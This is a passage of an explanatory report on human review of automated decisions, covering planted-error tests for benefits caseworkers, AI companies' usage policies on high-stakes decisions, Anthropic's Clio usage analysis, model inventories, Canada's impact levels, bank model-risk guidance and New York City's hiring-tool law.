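| Team A | 2% | 60% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Team A | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Team A | 30% | 60% | 5% | 21.5% |
| Team B | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10.5% |

Team A works equally well in all three rows, but its override rate more than triples as the software gets worse. Team B has the same override rate as Team A when 10 per cent of flags are wrong, yet it catches only a quarter as many errors.

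The override rate becomes a worse measure of review when managers set a target for it. If a manager expects caseworkers to override at least 10 per cent of flags, they will do so, if necessary by clearing a few at random. A maximum is just as bad, because it discourages staff from objecting when a new rule makes most of the flags wrong.

The override rate is still useful as a warning. If it jumps from 10 to 40 per cent in a month, someone should find out why before the office acts on more flags. The ICO similarly says that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people dispute, the system itself may be at fault. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious unless there is separate evidence that the software is almost perfect.

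### Planting errors

The office can measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors. It could take closed files, remove the names, duplicate a salary record in each and add the resulting flags to the caseworkers' normal queue. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The office must ensure that the planted cases can't reach the payment system or change a real person's record.

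Suppose the office plants 50 errors and caseworkers catch 20, for a catch rate of 40 per cent. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50),

or roughly 26 to 54 per cent. The break-even catch rate worked out earlier was 42 per cent, so this test can't show whether the review is worth its cost. It does show that the office should not assume its caseworkers catch 80 or 90 per cent of errors like these. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 370 planted errors. At £40 per review, that is nearly £15,000 of caseworkers' time, compared with £2,000 for 50, plus the work of preparing the files.

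The formula treats the 50 results as independent. If only two caseworkers reviewed all the planted files, the results would depend heavily on those two people, and the uncertainty about the whole team would be greater than the formula gives. The office should spread the files across the staff and over several weeks.

The office can learn more from the same 50 files by varying one of the four conditions. Suppose 25 of them, chosen at random, include a payslip that reveals the duplicate, and the other 25 do not. Caseworkers catch 17 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. The total is still 20, but the catch rate is 68 per cent with a payslip and 12 per cent without one. The office has good reason to collect payslips, and little reason to expect that more time or training would help with files that lack them. It could test time in the same way by giving caseworkers five minutes for some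 files and 30 for others.

Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In the benefits office, planting 50 errors among 2,000 flags raises the share of wrong flags only from 10 to about 12 per cent. If just 1 per cent of flags were wrong to begin with, the same 50 would more than triple the share. Caseworkers might then become more alert during the test and miss more errors once it ended. Approval fatigue makes this more likely, so it is better to plant a few errors at a time throughout the year than many in one week.

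The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A salary of £900,000 for a part-time cleaner is easy to spot, so catching it is little evidence that caseworkers would notice an ordinary bonus recorded in the wrong month. The office can copy errors that claimants discovered on appeal, but it will then miss the kinds that nobody has discovered. Thoroughly checking a random sample of confirmed flags with employers can help find those.

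Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not which files contain them. If managers punish everyone who misses one, caseworkers may protect themselves by clearing any flag that looks slightly odd. They would then catch more planted errors but also clear more correct flags by mistake. The office therefore needs to check a sample of cleared flags, as well as the catch rate, before concluding that its reviewers have improved.

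## How organisations classify outputs and enforce the classification

The benefits office can plant errors to test how well its caseworkers review flags, but someone first has to decide that the flags need review. That decision can go out of date even if the software stays the same. A score that prompted a helpful phone call in January may be holding up payments by August.

Organisations mostly classify their own outputs, within legal limits. AI companies add further limits through the terms that customers must accept to build software on their models. An AI company can close a customer's account for breaking those terms, but a rejected job applicant is not a party to them and may not know which model ranked her.

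### OpenAI's change from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), introduced in October 2025, prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed 13 such areas, including employment, credit, insurance, medicine and migration. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, refers instead to high-stakes "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests.

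The new word matters most for agents. A claimant might ask an agent to report her monthly income, and the agent might mistake a repaid loan for wages and submit the form. At that point the benefits office has not decided anything, and arguably neither has the agent, so the 2025 rule might not have applied. The 2026 rule can apply to the submission itself.

OpenAI's changelog describes the new text as a clarification. The company had already given users of its Operator agent more specific instructions. *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells them not to automate investment transactions, and not to make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

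The 2026 policy does not define human review or specify what the reviewer should read, how long she needs or whether she must be able to overrule the software. OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers solely responsible for evaluating outputs, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Under this wording, an insurer whose doctors signed denials in 1.2 seconds each, as Cigna's did, could claim to have human review, though OpenAI could reject the claim.

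### Anthropic's requirement of professional review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first prohibited businesses from automating decisions about people's creditworthiness, employment or housing. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) contained this ban and also required a qualified professional to review legal, medical or financial advice before consumers received it.

Anthropic then replaced the ban with a condition. *Updating our Usage Policy* explained that customers use the company's products for analysis that informs decisions, some with significant consequences for individuals. The *Usage Policy* (2024) allowed customers to use Claude for loan approvals or résumé screening if a qualified professional reviewed each decision before it became final. The review requirement applied to advice for the public and to decisions about an individual.

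Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) limited the requirement to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification too, but it left a large gap, because an employer that bought screening software built on Claude could argue that the software's ranking of applicants passed from one business to another and that no applicant saw it.

The current policy no longer has that limit. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) dates the announcement to 8 October and the new rules to 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now applies to anyone who uses its products to make a recommendation about an individual in 11 areas, which include screening job candidates, pricing insurance and suspending benefits. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The customer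 must also tell the individual that it used AI.

A "qualified person" needs training or experience in the field, and needs a licence only if the law requires one for the work. An experienced benefits caseworker would therefore qualify. This was less clear when the policy asked for a professional.

Two of the policy's exclusions are risky for customers who read them quickly. One covers internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation. The one-page summary that omitted the employer's letter could fall under this exclusion, although it determined the outcome of the claimant's case. The other covers fixed rules and formulas that the model applies without judging the individual. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. This exclusion is understandable, since it would be odd for an AI company to require human review of every calculation, but it is not evidence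 that a rule is safe.

### Five cases under three policies

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated decisions in high-risk fields, such as employment, healthcare, housing and social welfare, if they have a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights. "Supervision" is looser than "review", because a person on the loop, who steps in only when something looks wrong, might count as supervising. Google may make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

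On a plain reading, the three policies give different answers in several ordinary cases.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software stops a benefit payment | Needs human review | Needs review by a qualified person | Needs human supervision |
| Software grants a benefit in full | Probably needs human review | Needs no review where the law permits | Needs no supervision, because the effect is not detrimental |
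| A caseworker cuts a payment after reading a model's summary | Her decision probably counts as review | The rule does not reach the summary if it recommends nothing | Her decision probably counts as supervision |
| An agent submits a claimant's income form | Probably needs human review | Probably outside the rule, since the agent recommends nothing | Probably outside the rule, unless the agent decides something |
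| Police ask a model whom to investigate for fraud | Needs OpenAI's approval as well as human review | Prohibited, even with review | Needs supervision, if being investigated counts as detrimental |

None of the three would clearly catch the misleading summary, so the benefits office has to find that problem itself.

The policies also treat favourable decisions differently. Anthropic exempts wholly favourable decisions about benefits, insurance claims and healthcare from review, but not those about jobs or loans. The exemption does not cover partial approvals, so a claimant who asks for £400 and receives £300 is still entitled to a review. Excluding jobs from the exemption makes sense because hiring one applicant means rejecting the others. The reason for excluding loans is less obvious, but approval may harm a borrower who can't afford the repayments.

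### What the companies can see

When an employer asks Claude to rank 1,000 applicants, Anthropic can in principle detect the request. But the request looks the same whether a recruiter then reads every file, 50 files or none, so more monitoring by Anthropic cannot show which happened. Similarly, a second caseworker who sees the same screen as the first cannot spot a duplicated salary.

Anthropic (2026) reported in January that it had banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and in July that it had banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Checking 11.4 million bans by hand at one minute each would take 190,000 hours, so the company presumably automates a large share of them. The totals cover breaches of several policies, including the rules on supported countries, so they don't show whether Anthropic has ever banned a customer for skipping human review.

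Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations. Its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives examples of misuse that include scams, attacks on Google's services and intimate images made without consent. Unsupervised decisions are not among the examples, but Google may still act on them because the list is not exhaustive. Users can appeal if Google restricts their accounts.

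Marks & Clerk ask how Anthropic's safety teams will stop prohibited uses in practice and whether contract terms are enough. Besides scanning requests, a company could, for example, ask large customers in employment or insurance to show how many cases each reviewer handles per day. These figures would be far more informative than the requests, but collecting them would take both sides time, and a customer that disliked being asked could switch to another supplier.

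### Clio, an analysis with two uses

Anthropic also has to classify an analysis of its own. Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, uses Claude to summarise what people do with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude describes each conversation briefly and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
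3. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude gives each remaining group a title and a summary.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

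Whether 94 per cent accuracy is good enough depends on the use. Suppose Clio files 3,000 conversations about writing under coding, and 3,000 about coding under writing. The errors cancel out, so a report on what people use Claude for would still have the right totals for both topics. But 6,000 conversations would be in the wrong group, which would be serious if anyone used the groups to act against the people who wrote them.

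The research version makes such action difficult because its outputs are descriptions and counts of groups and, according to Anthropic, never contain conversations. Anthropic also runs a version for safety work. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that staff can trace the safety version's results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised people can view them.

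The safety version can find abuse that a reviewer reading conversations one at a time would miss. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Only the pattern across accounts broke the rules, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also detected harmful translation requests that the company's existing classifiers had missed. Those classifiers had also wrongly flagged harmless conversations, including job seekers asking for help with their résumés.

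In the same December 2024 post, Anthropic said it did not use Clio's outputs for automated enforcement "at this time". Staff look at suspicious groups, identify accounts for further review and then decide whether to act. This is sensible, but the safety version is still not purely advisory, because it can lead staff to review accounts they would not otherwise have looked at, much as the Dutch risk model determined which families officials checked. Whether it also determines bans depends on what reviewers read and how often they clear an account, and Anthropic gives no figures for either in the post. The statement is also almost two years old and covered only Anthropic's practice at the time, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic does now.

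### A score that changes jobs

The benefits office could face the same problem with much simpler software. In this invented example, it starts giving each claimant a contact score in January, which estimates how likely she is to misreport her income the following month. The helpline phones the 200 highest-scoring claimants and offers help with the form. Eighty of them would have filled it in correctly anyway, but the office accepts this because the only consequence is 80 unnecessary phone calls.

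In May a short-staffed team leader asks for the scores so that her caseworkers can check high-scoring claims first. In August a programmer connects the scores to the payment system, which starts holding payments to the 200 highest-scoring claimants until they send a payslip. The score is as accurate as it was in January, but its mistakes now cause 80 late payments a month instead of 80 phone calls.

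Everyone acted reasonably. The team leader had too many claims to check, and the programmer was automating what her team already did. But nobody asked whether a score good enough to prompt a phone call was good enough to delay someone's rent. If the software ran on Claude, Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to review the August use, because the policy covers suspending benefits. It probably would not require review of the January use, although Anthropic would receive identical requests in both months.

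### An inventory of analyses

The confirmation record described earlier documents approval of one specification. An inventory lists every analysis the organisation runs, along with who may use each one and for what purpose. The office could have added this entry in January.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Analysis | Contact score: the chance that a claimant will misreport her income next month |
| Class | Advisory, with little harm from errors |
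| Permitted use | Phoning 200 claimants a month to offer help with the form |
| Permitted users | The helpline team |
| Owner | Priya Nair, head of the helpline |
| Required check | Each quarter, staff compare the scores of 100 claimants with the forms they later sent |
| Limits on release | The helpline receives 200 names in random order, without scores. The payment system cannot open the file. The software deletes it after 30 days. |
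| Classify again if | Another team or system wants the score, or being on the list starts to affect anyone's payment |

The entry for limits on release provides most of the protection against misuse. A payment system without permission to open the file can't use it by accident, whereas a "for helpline use only" label works only if everyone reads and obeys it. Removing the scores from the list also helps, because the team leader then can't sort her queue by them. The helpline loses very little, since it phones all 200 people anyway.

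Restricting who can open a file is not always enough, because the same person may be allowed to read a score but not to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) covers this distinction. It uses the term "action control" for limits on what a system may infer or do, and applies them at the moment of action. In the benefits office, the payment system could reject any hold that lacked the name of a caseworker and the document she had read. An employee could still copy 200 names into an email, so the office should also log who opens the file.

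The office would have had to classify the score again for each of the new uses in May and August. Software can detect both uses because a new person or system has to request access. Priya Nair should decide whether to refuse the request or reopen the classification, but she should approve a more harmful use only if someone who understands the effect of a late payment agrees.

### When staff agree more often

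A rising agreement rate should also prompt a review of the classification, because an advisory output can start to drive decisions without gaining any new users. In the running example, caseworkers accept 89.5 per cent of flags and mistakenly clear 5 per cent of the correct ones.

Suppose acceptance rises to 97 per cent over six months. Better software alone can't explain the rise, because caseworkers who still cleared 5 per cent of correct flags would accept only 95 per cent even if every flag were correct. The caseworkers must have changed. They may have become better at recognising correct flags, or they may have stopped reading the files.

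The office can use planted errors to find out which, or withhold some flags to measure how much they influence decisions. Until it knows, it should treat the flags as driving decisions. A fixed trigger, such as a rise of three percentage points over two months, is better than a manager's judgment, because the manager may be pleased that the work is going faster. With 2,000 flags a month, a rise that large would rarely happen by chance.

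### Canada's four impact levels

The Canadian government requires its departments to classify automated systems by the harm they could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Before using one, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels.

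| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little impact, reversible and brief | Software alone |
| II | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | Software alone |
| III | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

This is simpler than measuring how much an output influences officials. A department can estimate whether losing a benefit is reversible without knowing how many minutes caseworkers spend on each file. The contact score would probably be Level I in January. By August it would be higher, and the department would have to update its assessment because the system's scope had changed, even though the software had not.

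The levels depend on a questionnaire that gives points for risk and for measures that reduce it, such as consultation and data checks. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for these measures can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 55 per cent of the maximum for risk is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 47 per cent, which is Level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. Such measures do reduce some errors, but they don't make an eviction easier to reverse, so they seem a poor reason to remove the last check on a decision that could cause one.

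Departments complete the questionnaire themselves and have an interest in a low score. The directive partly counters this by requiring them to publish the results, so journalists or charities can question the answers. It also requires outside experts to review systems from Level II upwards. Levels III and IV guarantee only that a person makes the decision, and that person still needs evidence, time, competence and authority.

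### Bank guidance on model risk

American banks have kept inventories of this kind for years. In 2011 two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. It defined a model broadly as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers credit scores and loss forecasts.

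SR 11-7 identified two sources of risk. A model can contain an error, or a bank can use a sound model for the wrong purpose. The contact score is an example of the second. Similarly, a bank might build a model to decide who should receive credit card advertisements and later use it to set credit limits. The guidance therefore called for the inventory to record each model's purpose, its actual use and any restrictions on that use.

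It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are independent of the model's developers, understand the subject and have enough influence to get changes made. These requirements are close to the conditions for good human review, but bank validators apply them to the model, not to each decision. Reviewing the model is a suitable way to find an error that affects a whole batch, such as Robodebt's averaging rule, but not an error in a single record, such as a salary that one employer filed twice.

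Bank examiners can ask to see the inventory and the validators' work, so a bank is less free than most organisations to classify a model for its own convenience. The 2026 successor to SR 11-7 still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI but excludes generative and agentic AI, a gap that matters more because of the examiners' role.

There is a reasonable argument for waiting, since the methods used to validate a credit score do not transfer easily to a language model that writes a different paragraph each time. But the exclusion creates an odd incentive. If a bank replaces a statistical score with a language model that reads the application and recommends a loan, the new output may be harder to check and yet fall outside the guidance. The bank still has to manage its risks and obey lending law. It would be wise to put the language model in the same inventory, with the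 same restrictions on use, because the model affects the borrower in the same way.

### New York City's exempt employers

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. However, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and they do not have to publish their reasoning.

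The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. In the earlier example, the software's output had a fifth of the weight but determined that Ben got the job instead of Ana. The New York law would not cover the software because the interview had more weight.

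Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that a recruiter's involvement exempted them. A missing audit looks the same whether or not the employer broke the law, a problem the researchers called "null compliance".

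The city's enforcement did little to tell the cases apart. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that it had received only two in two years. That is what one would expect if most candidates never learn that software ranked them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors did not prove that these were violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgments.

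Employers know their own hiring process better than any regulator, so it makes sense for them to make the first judgment. The city could keep that arrangement but require every employer that uses ranking software to publish a short statement of why it considers itself exempt, including the weight it gives the score and the share of applications that a person reads. This would cost much less than a bias audit. An employer that claimed its two recruiters read all 10,000 applications received in a week would have to explain how they did so.
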